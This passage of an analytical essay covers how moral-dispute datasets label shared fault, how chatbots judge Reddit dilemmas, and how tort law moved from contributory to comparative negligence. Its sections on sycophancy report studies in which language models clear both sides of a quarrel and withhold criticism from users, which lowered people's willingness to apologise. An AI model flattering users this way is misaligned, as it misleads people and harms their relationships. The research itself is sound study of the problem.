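| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 100% |

After merging, all four stories have the same soft label, 0.5. In the third, every voter blames Ana and they disagree only about Ben. In the fourth, nobody blames her. Dropping the rare verdicts instead makes the votes on these two stories unanimous, in opposite directions. Across the whole Scruples pool, though, "author is wrong" makes up 35.3 percent after merging and 35.4 percent after dropping, so a dataset's overall frequencies don't show how either method changed the labels of individual stories.

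In the first row, 50 people blame only Ben and 50 blame only Ana, so none of them thinks the two share the blame. This row is the easiest to misread, because a 50–50 vote looks like a finding of equal blame. If everyone thought Ben and Ana shared the blame, there would be 100 votes for "both", and even those votes wouldn't show whether the two were equally to blame.

The same difficulty affects measures built on merged votes. Chen and colleagues define controversy as the share of votes on the losing side after merging, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. A story with 50 YTA and 50 ESH votes would score 0, although its voters are split evenly on whether the other person did anything wrong.

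### A loss function that separates disagreement from uncertainty

Lourie and colleagues separate disagreement from uncertainty by making one change to an ordinary classifier. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that computes e^z from the network's raw score z for each verdict, then divides it by the sum over all verdicts so that the results add up to 1. Lourie and colleagues left out the division, so their model outputs a positive number, α = e^z, for each verdict. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the probability of every possible split of opinion. Their proportions still give the expected split, and their sum A shows the model's confidence in it.

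During training, the loss compares these numbers with the actual vote counts. For a story with N votes, of which Y_j are for verdict j, the model's probability for the counts is

P = N! / ∏ Y_j! × Γ(A) / Γ(A + N) × ∏ Γ(Y_j + α_j) / Γ(α_j)

where ∏ means a product over the verdicts and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The loss is −ln P. The formula is called the Dirichlet-multinomial because it takes the usual (multinomial) probability of the counts for a given split and averages it over all the splits that the Dirichlet distribution allows.

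Suppose two models predict how ten votes will divide between two verdicts. The unsure model outputs 1 and 1, and the confident one outputs 50 and 50. Both predict an even split on average.

| Actual votes | Loss for outputs 1 and 1 | Loss for outputs 50 and 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–5 | 2.40 | 1.45 |
| 10–0 | 2.40 | 6.52 |

The confident model does better if people are divided and much worse if they agree. Training therefore raises A on the kinds of story where the model's expected splits are accurate and lowers it on the others. The change requires only the vote counts and a different line of code for the loss. However, the scores Lourie and colleagues report depend only on the expected split, so they do not measure whether the model's confidence in that split was justified.

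### The comparison of hard and soft labels

In a controlled experiment, Lourie and colleagues trained RoBERTa, one of the stronger language models of the time, on the same stories with four different targets. They reported F1 and cross-entropy against the votes. F1 combines the share of a model's picks for a verdict that are right with the share of that verdict's cases it finds. They averaged F1 over the five verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. For cross-entropy, lower is better.

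| Training target | F1 | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority verdict (hard label) | 0.278 | 1.043 |
| Fraction of votes for each verdict (soft label) | 0.346 | 1.027 |
| Every vote as a separate example | 0.239 | 1.045 |
| Vote counts with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss | 0.296 | 1.027 |
| Estimated best possible score | 0.682 | 0.735 |

The last row shows Lourie and colleagues' estimate of how well an ideal predictor would do if it knew every story's true split of opinion but not which votes were collected. Such a predictor would still make errors because people disagree. To make the estimate, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the vote counts across all stories, used it to simulate plausible true splits for each story, and averaged the resulting scores.

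Soft labels improved RoBERTa's F1 by a quarter, but F1 for BERT, an older model, fell slightly, from 0.218 to 0.212. Cross-entropy, which is more relevant to calibration, improved for both models, but the improvement for RoBERTa was tiny. Its drop from 1.043 to 1.027 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to a vote rose from 35.2 to 35.8 percent. The ideal predictor would have given 48 percent, so soft labels closed about 5 percent of the gap.

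The comparison probably understates the effect of soft labels. The researchers chose every model's settings by how well its output matched the full votes, then rescaled its confidence to improve the match. This removed some of the hard-label model's overconfidence before scoring. Lourie and colleagues suggest that training on separate votes scored low because stories with thousands of comments dominated the training. If each story had equal weight, training on individual votes should work about as well as training on fractions. *Same Target, Different Basins* explains that a single vote pushes the model's predicted probabilities toward one verdict, while a soft label pushes them toward the fractions of votes for each verdict. The two pushes are identical on average when votes are drawn in proportion to those fractions.

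A larger obstacle was that the models could hardly follow the stories. Scruples has a second part, in which five crowdworkers decided which of two short acts was less ethical. In one pair, all five judged telling a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. On this part, RoBERTa's F1 with hard labels was 0.757, close to the human score of 0.807. Soft labels again helped only a little, lowering the cross-entropy from 0.578 to 0.570, about a tenth of the way to the estimated best of 0.495. These results are from the time of BERT and RoBERTa and are weak evidence of what a current model would gain from soft labels.

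### Newer evidence on vote distributions

Soft labels have produced much larger gains on images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), by Peterson and colleagues, used over 500,000 human judgments on 10,000 photographs, about 50 per photograph. For several network designs, training on these judgments cut the loss against people's votes from 0.42–0.51 to just under 0.3. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), new annotations improved accuracy partly by correcting wrong labels. On an ambiguous set of images, soft labels then added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy over the corrected majority label. Moral stories are ambiguous too, so these results suggest that soft labels should also help with them, given enough votes and a model that understands the text.

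Soft labels may help even when each example has few votes. Singh and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's uncertainty about each example and how much people disagreed about it. Soft labels raised this correlation from 0.130 to 0.284 for sentence pairs with 100 votes each, and by 24 percent for politeness ratings with an average of 6.7 votes, which is close to the median in Scruples.

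Recent work on disagreement has also changed how researchers score predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for such systems in which 15 teams predicted people's judgments of sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. The organizers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier research had found to behave counterintuitively, with measures of distance between the predicted and actual votes. For ratings on a scale, they chose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many votes would have to move, and how far, for the prediction to match the actual votes. This would suit graded blame. If everybody rates Ben's fault at 5 out of 10, a confident forecast of 6 is off by about one point and a confident forecast of 10 by about five. Cross-entropy would penalize both forecasts equally if they gave the same small probability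 to 5.

The three best teams predicted how each annotator would label an example and then added up the predictions, rather than predicting the vote distribution directly. In the top team's experiments, most of the gains came from including examples of an annotator's earlier labels, while demographic details such as age and gender gave almost no benefit. Smaller models trained directly on distributions were competitive in some tasks. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who took second place with a large model and example prompts, concluded in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that such training deserves more study. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The voters on a forum story are whoever happens to be reading that day, so a method that depends on knowing them may not carry over.

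The clearest recent result on moral data comes from prompting rather than training. Russo and colleagues asked language models to judge each forum dilemma as many times as people had voted on it, then compared the split in the models' verdicts with the split in the human votes. The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of different models by 22. Where people were almost evenly divided, the panel's error rose to about 30 points, because even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time. The researchers then extracted 60 values, such as autonomy and honesty, from people's explanations of their votes. Before each verdict, they gave the model a random selection of these values, weighted by how often people invoke them on that topic. This cut the average error from 22 to 8 points, and from 24 to 11 on 300 dilemmas that weren't used to build the list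 of values.

So current models can come fairly close to a community's split of opinion if something supplies the variety. But the method needs many queries per dilemma and thousands of explanations from that community. Its target also contained only YTA and NTA votes, so a model that matched it perfectly could still be unable to recognize a story in which both sides, or neither, had done wrong.

Fine-tuning on people's moral choices has given mixed results. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58 percent of held-out decisions before training and 77 percent afterwards, when it was about as accurate as a simple decision tree. In a second version, people could also choose to flip a coin. The original models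 never flipped, but the trained models often did. More than 60 percent of the trained models' flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training made the models more likely to express indecision without teaching them when it is appropriate. That may be right, but the mismatch figures are weak evidence for it. Suppose people flip a coin 20 percent of the time, regardless of the case. A model that flipped at the same rate would still place 80 percent of its coin flips on cases where the person had chosen, because nobody can predict which individual will flip. A better test of calibration would group similar cases and compare the model's stated probability of a coin flip with how often people flipped.

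Accuracy can also mislead in a simpler way, when a model gives the more common answer every time. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,190 human answers about whether a division of resources was fair. In some conditions, the accuracy of one model, Phi-4-14B, rose significantly because it switched from mostly answering "no" to always answering "yes," the more common human answer. Outside moral questions, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that training AI judges to match the distribution of people's preferences clearly improved their calibration. Settling the question that Scruples raised would require training a current model on moral vote distributions and then measuring its calibration against new votes, which none of these experiments did.

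### Recovering severity from binary labels

Votes on a verdict do not record how bad an act was. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2022) argued in *From Polarity to Intensity* that a program can infer this from binary labels alone. Their system, MoralScore, starts with lists of opposed words such as "careful" and "rash" and measures how close the words of a text are to each side. It then compares the text with others that have binary labels, and raises the score when the text seems more moral than they are. The output is a single number, which should be lower for killing a child than for speeding.

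Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of MoralScore on 100 short texts, each describing an action and its consequence, that five people had ranked from most to least moral. The two versions misplaced a text by an average of 17.4 and 18.5 places, compared with 12.1 places among the three annotators who agreed most. A model trained on five-point human ratings was off by 30.9 places, little better than the 33 expected from a random order.

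Most of this apparent success for binary labels comes from separating moral texts from immoral ones. If half of the 100 texts were immoral, as in the dataset they came from, a program that sorted the two halves perfectly and then shuffled each at random would be off by about 17 places. Ranking the immoral texts among themselves is a better test, and a random order there would also be off by about 17. The two versions of MoralScore were off by 14.4 and 12.9 places, the model trained on ratings by 14.0, and people by 8.5. MoralScore therefore captures some severity, but one version did no better than the model trained on ratings and the other did only slightly better.

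The version that scored 12.9 also relied on a model that Lourie and colleagues had trained on the pairs of acts in Scruples to judge which of two texts was more ethical. For each pair, people had judged which act was worse, and a binary label lacks that kind of information.

### One narrator, one community, five blunt verdicts

Only one side tells the story, regardless of the forum's instructions. A narrator can leave out their own lapse or the other person's excuse, and readers cannot vote for shared fault based on conduct they never hear about. Wording may matter too. Zhou and colleagues found that narrators whom the forum blamed described themselves slightly more often as acting and slightly less often as being acted upon. These differences were statistically clear. They may mean that readers react to the phrasing, or that people who feel guilty describe events differently, but the study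 could not distinguish between these explanations.

The voters also don't represent people in general. Russo and colleagues note that the forum has more than 22 million members but attracts English speakers who are comfortable discussing private matters online, and that it probably reflects Western norms. Lourie and colleagues warn against applying one community's norms to another.

Like the upvotes behind ETHICS, the votes in Scruples aren't independent judgments, although commenters reach the reply form before the other comments. Chen and colleagues had 2,159 people judge forum dilemmas, showed some of them how the forum had voted, and let them all answer again. Among people shown nothing about the vote, 5.3 percent of answers changed or became less confident, compared with 15.9 percent among people shown only the vote split. Early comments may therefore make some forum votes more lopsided.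 A soft label also counts all votes equally, even though some commenters are sure and others hesitant.

Finally, the forum has no verdict for a minor lapse. YTA and ESH condemn people in words that most would reserve for bad behavior. A reader who thinks that Ben rode a little too fast and that Ana should probably have remembered the brake must either declare that everyone sucks or clear at least one of them. Many such readers may choose NAH or NTA, so the 4.8 percent of votes for shared fault may understate how often people see some fault on both sides.

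## Chatbots asked who is at fault

A chatbot, like a forum voter, can choose shared fault or no fault if the prompt offers those verdicts. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven language models 10,826 stories from r/AmItheAsshole. The prompt included the forum's definitions of its five verdicts and asked for one verdict and a paragraph of explanation. They compared the models' verdicts with the one in each story's top-voted comment.

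The table shows how often the forum and four of the models chose each verdict, in percent.

| | Only the other party at fault | Only the narrator at fault | Both at fault | Nobody at fault | More information needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum | 76.4 | 17 | about 2 | about 2 | about 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8 | 14.7 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 79.2 | 5.1 | 15.1 | 0 |
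| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 11.3 |

Claude Haiku blamed only the other party in 87 percent of stories, and PaLM 2 Bison did so in 88 percent. Both gave the three rarer verdicts in under 5 percent of stories combined. GPT-4's split between the two common verdicts, 75 and 12.7 percent, was the closest to the forum's. The figures printed for its rarer verdicts must be wrong, since its percentages for all five verdicts add up to only 88.

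A model can often answer "both" without being good at recognizing shared fault. The forum chose that verdict for about 2 percent of stories and Mistral for 35.5 percent, so at most about one in 18 of Mistral's shared-fault verdicts can match the forum's. Mistral agreed with itself over three runs much more than chance would produce, scoring 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but its agreement with every other model was below zero. Together, the seven models did carry some information about the rare verdicts. As the number of models choosing shared fault for a story rose, up to five, so did the fraction of forum comments that chose it.

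A chatbot's explanation can also contradict its verdict. In one story, the narrator refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety. Claude Haiku chose the verdict that blames only the sister, then wrote that her request "was reasonable". Gemma chose shared fault but criticized only the sister, and wrote that the narrator shouldn't feel obligated to help. Claude Haiku's explanation fits a verdict that no one is at fault, and Gemma's fits one that blames only the sister, so verdict counts are a rough guide to the judgments in the explanations.

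These are old models, and three of the seven were small enough for the researchers to run on their own hardware. The extreme figures for Llama and Mistral may be weak evidence about current systems.

### Verdicts that change when the story is reworded

For their rewording experiment, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used four newer models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They had each model judge all 2,939 original stories three times and took the majority verdict as the starting point. Each story had 11 reworded versions: three with small edits, two with a different point of view, and six with a sentence that made the narrator look better or worse.

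| Starting verdict | Changed after rewording |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody at fault | 54.0% |
| Both at fault | 50.6% |
| Only the narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Only the other party at fault | 8.9% |

In discussing one example, the paper gives 30.2 percent for no-fault verdicts instead of 54.0. This is probably a mistake, because 54.0 appears twice in the detailed results, and 30.2 percent is how often Qwen's verdicts of all kinds changed after a shift in point of view.

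The exact rates at which verdicts changed are doubtful because they don't match the overall rate. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6 percent of the starting verdicts. Even if all the others had changed only 29.8 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 18 percent, but the paper reports 12.4 percent. The ranking of verdicts by stability is more credible, because when the researchers varied the prompt instead of the story, no-fault verdicts were again the least stable and verdicts against the other party were by far the most stable.

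In one example, a man's girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to change her mind. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and left his actions unchanged. Three models now blamed him alone and described him as paternalistic or judgmental.

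A binary label for whether the narrator is at fault would hide many of the changes in verdict. Of all the changes after rewording, 42 percent did not affect whether the narrator was at fault, such as a change from shared fault to the narrator's sole fault. Counting only the other 58 percent would lower the overall rate of change from 12.4 to about 7 percent, which is a fair way to count for a narrator who only wants to know whether to apologize.

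Changing the point of view had the largest effect, moving verdicts away from sole fault and towards shared fault or no fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the narration, but they also changed the answer options. They used the forum's options, including "Everyone Sucks Here", for the original posts, and neutral ones, such as "everyone at fault", for the third-person versions. If two people have each committed a minor lapse, "everyone at fault" fits much better than "Everyone Sucks Here", so the milder labels may account for some of the shift.

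The third-person versions can also hide people's gender. In one, "he gave me his old gaming chair" became a sentence about "their partner". This could matter if models blame men and women differently, as *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* suggests.

### Real ambiguity or poorly learned verdicts

Shared-fault and no-fault verdicts may be fragile because the stories behind them are ambiguous. If Ben rode only slightly too fast and Ana had only half noticed the brake, several verdicts are defensible, and a small change of emphasis could reasonably change which one a model gives. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour this explanation. They found that rewording tended to change a model's verdict on the same stories where it gave varying answers to identical text, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 in the detailed results. Among models that write out their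 reasoning before answering, when one reconsidered its conclusion, the others did so for the same story 85 percent of the time. This suggests that the difficulty lies in the story rather than in one model's quirks.

Language models learn from overlapping text and may share weaknesses, so stories that are difficult for several models aren't necessarily difficult for people. If shared fault is rare in that text, the models may all have learned it poorly. The earlier study fits this explanation. Its models gave the no-fault verdict on anywhere from 0 to 39 percent of the same stories, so they can't all have learned the same meaning for it.

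A verdict can also change often when stories are reworded simply because it is rare, even if no story is ambiguous. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 stories clearly involve shared fault and the rest clearly don't. A model recognizes shared fault 90 percent of the time and wrongly sees it in 5 percent of the other stories. It will label 84 stories "shared fault", 36 correctly and 48 wrongly. If its mistakes on the reworded stories are independent of its mistakes on the originals, most of the 48 wrong verdicts will change, along with a few of the 36 correct ones. In total, 59 percent of its shared-fault verdicts change, compared with 5 percent of its other verdicts. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this effect but does not remove it when a mistake depends on the wording, since all three runs use the same text.

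This arithmetic applies to any minority verdict, including one that blames a single person. That fits the results for different prompts, where verdicts against the narrator alone changed 80.0 percent of the time and shared-fault verdicts 79.6 percent. Only the majority verdict, against the other party, was much more stable, changing 40.5 percent of the time. So a verdict's stability may depend more on how common it is than on whether it splits the blame.

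The forum's votes could help decide between these explanations. If voters split on the stories where models waver, the ambiguity is probably real. If nearly all voters chose shared fault but the models still wavered, the models have learned the category badly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't report this comparison. Their results fit a mixture of both explanations. The results are not a good reason to drop the rare verdicts, because a model that has learned a category poorly may need more examples of it.

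### Explaining first and free-form advice

Requiring a model to explain itself before giving a verdict might lead to verdicts that reflect more of what each person did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 1,200 stories and rewordings, sampled so that GPT-4.1 had given each of the four main verdicts equally often. Explaining first slightly lowered the proportion of verdicts that blamed one person alone, as expected, from 71.0 to 67.2 percent. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, had a larger effect, raising the proportion to 78.8 percent, although this change was technical and had no moral content.

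Explaining first changed 22.8 percent of individual verdicts on the original stories in this sample. When models judged the same text again, 8.3 percent of verdicts changed, but that figure comes from the full set of stories. The sample has a much larger share of fragile verdicts, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Reasoning models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts, which is not a clear improvement.

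Free-form prompting made a much bigger difference. The models received only the story, with no list of verdicts and no instruction to judge, and another language model sorted their replies into the five categories. Verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and 21.0 percent of replies contained no verdict. The sorting model agreed with the two human raters on only about half of the replies and applied the "no verdict" label about twice as often as they did. It was much better at telling whether a reply faulted the narrator, and by that measure the change clearly favored narrators. Free-form prompting cleared the narrator in 775 cases and newly blamed the narrator in 100.

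People who ask chatbots for advice rarely give them a list of verdicts to choose from, so free-form replies better reflect ordinary use. If Ben describes the accident and asks what to do now, he is less likely to hear that he rode too fast than if he asks for a verdict.

### Rater agreement on two and five categories

The human raters who checked the sorting also provide the best argument for coarse labels in this group of studies. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57 with five categories and 0.76 with two. Kappa allows for the fact that two people who guess will agree more often when there are fewer options:

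κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept using the categories at the same rates but ignored the replies. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 21 percent for five categories and 53 percent for two. With five categories, the raters agreed on 66.1 percent of replies, which gives a kappa of (0.661 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.57. With two categories, kappa was 0.76, so the higher agreement on the coarse label isn't just an effect of having fewer options.

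But the raters were interpreting what a chatbot had written, not judging the stories, and a hedged reply can be hard to classify even when the quarrel is simple. An appendix reports that only 59 replies remained after the researchers removed duplicates, with a kappa of 0.59 for five categories. Each kappa therefore has a margin of error of roughly 0.15. Nobody asked the raters a separate yes-or-no question about the other party, so the figures can't show whether two simple questions would be as reliable as one.

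### Clearing both sides of one quarrel

When a chatbot sides with the narrator, the cause may be sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, or a lenient standard that the model applies to everybody. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models cleared 42 percent of narrators whom the forum had blamed, which fits either explanation. A later version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added a test meant to distinguish between the two explanations.

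The test uses 1,591 posts in which the forum sided with the narrator. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view, and 11 models judged both versions. The models were told to answer only YTA or NTA, the forum's codes for blaming or clearing the narrator. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model answered NTA to both people. In one pair, a mother had told her daughter she was young and stupid and knew nothing, and the daughter later refused to help her. GPT-4o cleared both, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

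On average, the models cleared both sides in 48 percent of pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o, and between 49 and 68 percent for the seven models with downloadable weights.

Cheng and colleagues write that a model without this bias should give the two sides opposite verdicts. But whether opposite verdicts are right depends on who was at fault, as the bicycle accident shows.

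| Who was at fault | Correct answer to Ben | Correct answer to Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Ben | At fault | Not at fault |
| Only Ana | Not at fault | At fault |
| Both | At fault | At fault |
| Neither | Not at fault | Not at fault |

Opposite verdicts are right only when exactly one person is at fault. If the brake failed without warning while Ben was riding carefully, a model that clears them both is correct. Clearing both is a contradiction only if somebody did something wrong, or if NTA has the forum's full meaning, that the other person is to blame. A model that may answer only YTA or NTA cannot indicate that nobody was at fault, so it appears sycophantic if it clears both people and can appear consistent only by blaming someone innocent.

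The choice of stories removes much of this problem. Every pair starts from a post in which the forum sided with the narrator, which by the forum's definition means the other party was at fault. Some voters probably use NTA when they think nobody did wrong, as in the story of the salesperson at the door, so a few pairs may have nobody at fault. Such pairs are unlikely to explain the high scores, because Claude and Gemini cleared both sides in only 15 percent of the same pairs. If faultless stories explained rates above 60 percent, those two models would have to be blaming innocent people in most of the pairs.

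The score also misses errors in the other direction, because any answer other than two NTAs counts as a success. A model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score of 0, and so would one that refused to answer. Cheng and colleagues mark several of their retrained models, including two that scored 0, as failing to give a verdict on most prompts. A model that correctly blamed both people for a shared fault would also score 0, so the score would not distinguish it from a model that blamed every narrator or refused to answer.

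### Flattery or a one-sided account

Two verdicts contradict each other only if both accounts contain the same relevant facts. Ana may leave out that she knew about the brake, and Ben may leave out how fast he was going. A judge who reads and believes each account separately could then clear both of them without flattering either.

Rewriting by a language model adds to this problem. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Excluding those posts lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Most of the effect remained, but a sizeable part of the original figure apparently came from comparing stories that no longer matched.

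Cheng and colleagues also told the stories in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the user. The rate of double acquittals fell from 40 to 35 percent for GPT-4o and rose from 67 to 68 percent for Llama-70B. Since the rate should have fallen sharply if flattery were the main cause, these results suggest that many double acquittals come from accepting one person's version of events.

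*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 forum posts. The models first commented on "the narrator's actions" in each post, then received the same text as an ordinary message from a user. When addressing the user, they dropped between 27.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgments. Changes in the opposite direction were rare. This design is cleaner than the two-sided test because it doesn't require rewriting the story or assuming who was at fault.

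However, the user's message also came without a request to evaluate anyone. A reply that offers only sympathy counts as finding no wrongdoing, even if it contains no judgment. In the third-person version of the two-sided test, where the models still had to give a verdict, changing who was being judged made little difference. Removing the request for a verdict made a large difference both here and in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-form condition. The absence of a request may therefore matter more than the user being the one judged. Asking models for verdicts on users' own posts and strangers' posts in the same words would settle this.

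Li and colleagues also gave the models information about the user's mood. Gemini withheld even more criticism with this information, by 17 to 25 percentage points. Across most models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

### Different results from the same model

Newer models still tell both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault, and how often they do so depends on how people access them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the two-sided test on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs. It compared each provider's public chat website with its API, the connection through which other programs query the model. Researchers mostly test through the API, although the public mostly uses the website.

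DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of pairs through the API but in only 43.0 percent on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website than through the API. The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also statistically significant. These differences are unlikely to be noise, since Klem and Peters submitted every website prompt three times in fresh conversations and 91.4 percent of pairs got the same result all three times.

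Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may help explain DeepSeek's greater consistency on the website. The evidence for this is weak because they tested only one Chinese model, and a cultural explanation would also have to account for DeepSeek's 82.3 percent through the API. Hidden instructions on the website are a simpler possible explanation, though Klem and Peters could not examine them.

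They also argue that favouring both sides "requires inconsistent moral judgments". This argument has the same weakness as the original test, since their prompts also allowed only YTA or NTA. Because both access routes received the same pairs, stories in which no one is at fault can't explain the difference between the routes, but they may raise the rates for both.

### Possible causes

None of these studies shows that binary training labels cause models to waver over shared fault or to clear both sides. They all tested finished chatbots, already trained on enormous amounts of text and many kinds of feedback. None compared the verdicts of two models that were identical except that one was trained on binary labels and the other on richer ones. The experiments that required a model to answer YTA or NTA show the effect of restricting its answers, not its training labels.

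Training on people's preferences may also make chatbots side with users. Many developers train chatbots on pairs of replies in which people marked the one they preferred. Cheng and colleagues examined such pairs for advice questions and found that 38 percent of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. This modest difference doesn't prove that the preference data makes models side with users, but training repeats the comparison many times, which could amplify the difference.

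The gap between the website and the API is also hard to attribute to training labels. If DeepSeek runs the same model in both places, something added after training cut its rate of double acquittals nearly in half. Binary labels could still contribute, for instance by giving a model few stories in which both people did wrong.

### Effects on willingness to apologize

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which several of the ELEPHANT researchers published in *Science* in March 2026, reports that siding with users affects what they intend to do next. Its three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the forum had blamed the narrator. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done, and rated on a seven-point scale how right they felt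 and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right, after endorsement | Willingness to make amends, after endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 62% higher | 28% lower |
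| Imagined dispute, with the reply's stated source varied | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received endorsement with people who received disapproval. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received disapproval. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no clear difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that it came from a human or an AI. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better and trusted their source more, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep them.

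The drop in the live chats was only about half a point on the seven-point scale, but it is probably the best guide to everyday use because the conflicts were real. Each chat lasted eight turns, and longer use may have a larger effect. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci, a researcher outside the study who has found that sycophancy tends to worsen the longer people interact with a model.

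The experiments lacked a neutral reply. The researchers tried to include one, but participants often took it as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from endorsement making people less willing to apologize and how much from disapproval making them more willing. The four imagined disputes came from posts in which the forum blamed the narrator, so it was reasonable to want an apology. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had little to apologize for.

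The study also compares only endorsing and disapproving replies. In exploratory analyses, the endorsing replies were much less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which the researchers suggest is one reason for the effect. Neither type was designed to explain how each side had contributed. Someone like Ben might be more willing to apologize for his speed if the chatbot also acknowledged that Ana should have mentioned the brake, or he might use her lapse as an excuse. The experiments don't show which, because no group received such a reply.

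## Comparative fault: how the law replaced all-or-nothing with shares

If Ben sues Ana over the bicycle accident, the court must decide how his own carelessness affects his compensation. Through the nineteenth century and much of the twentieth, English and American courts mostly applied an all-or-nothing rule called contributory negligence. Under this rule, Ben would receive nothing if his carelessness had contributed even slightly to his injury, however careless Ana had been. Most courts now apply comparative fault, which reduces Ben's compensation by his share of the fault. The change resembles a move from binary to apportioned labels, and judges had to argue about what the shares mean and what to do when they are hard to set.

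### The pole and the donkey

Lawyers usually trace the old all-or-nothing rule to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, decided by the English Court of King's Bench in 1809. A man repairing his house in Derby had put a pole across part of the road. The claimant left a pub at eight on an August evening, rode through the streets as fast as his horse could go, hit the pole and was badly hurt. There was still enough light to see the pole from 100 yards away. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, said the claim could succeed only if the person who made the obstruction was at fault and the rider had taken ordinary care. The rider had not, so he got nothing. Another judge thought the accident was "entirely" the rider's own fault, even though someone else had blocked part of the road.

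Under this rule, Ben would win only if Ana was at fault and he was not. He would get nothing if both were at fault, if only he was, or if neither was.

Judges soon made an exception. In *Davies v. Mann*, an 1842 Exchequer case, a man had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it grazing on a highway. A wagon came down a slope at "a smartish pace", with its driver some distance behind the horses, and killed the donkey. The defence argued that neither side can recover when both are at fault. The judges rejected this because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. One of them reasoned that otherwise a man could justify driving over someone asleep in the road. American lawyers call the exception "last clear chance" because the loss falls on whoever had the last chance to prevent the accident.

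The exception helped some careless claimants, but it was also all-or-nothing. The donkey's owner kept the jury's full award of 40 shillings, with no reduction for leaving a hobbled animal in the road. Courts also often struggled to tell whose carelessness came last. In 1916, judges extended the exception to defendants who would have had the last chance to avoid the accident if they had not been careless earlier (Van Dongen and Verdam, 2016, *The Development of the Concept of Contributory Negligence in English Common Law*). In 1922, judges restricted it to cases where the two careless acts were clearly separate in time.

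### Juries and admiralty courts divided losses anyway

Some juries ignored the all-or-nothing rule. In 1839, after a collision in which one ship sank, a jury awarded the claimant half of the damages, which surprised the judge and both parties. The foreman explained that "there were faults on both sides". In 1841, another jury awarded a quarter, despite strict instructions that the claimant's negligence should defeat the claim. Van Dongen and Verdam found only a handful of such English cases, too few to show how common the practice was. But the American scholar William Prosser later wrote that every trial lawyer knew juries did this.

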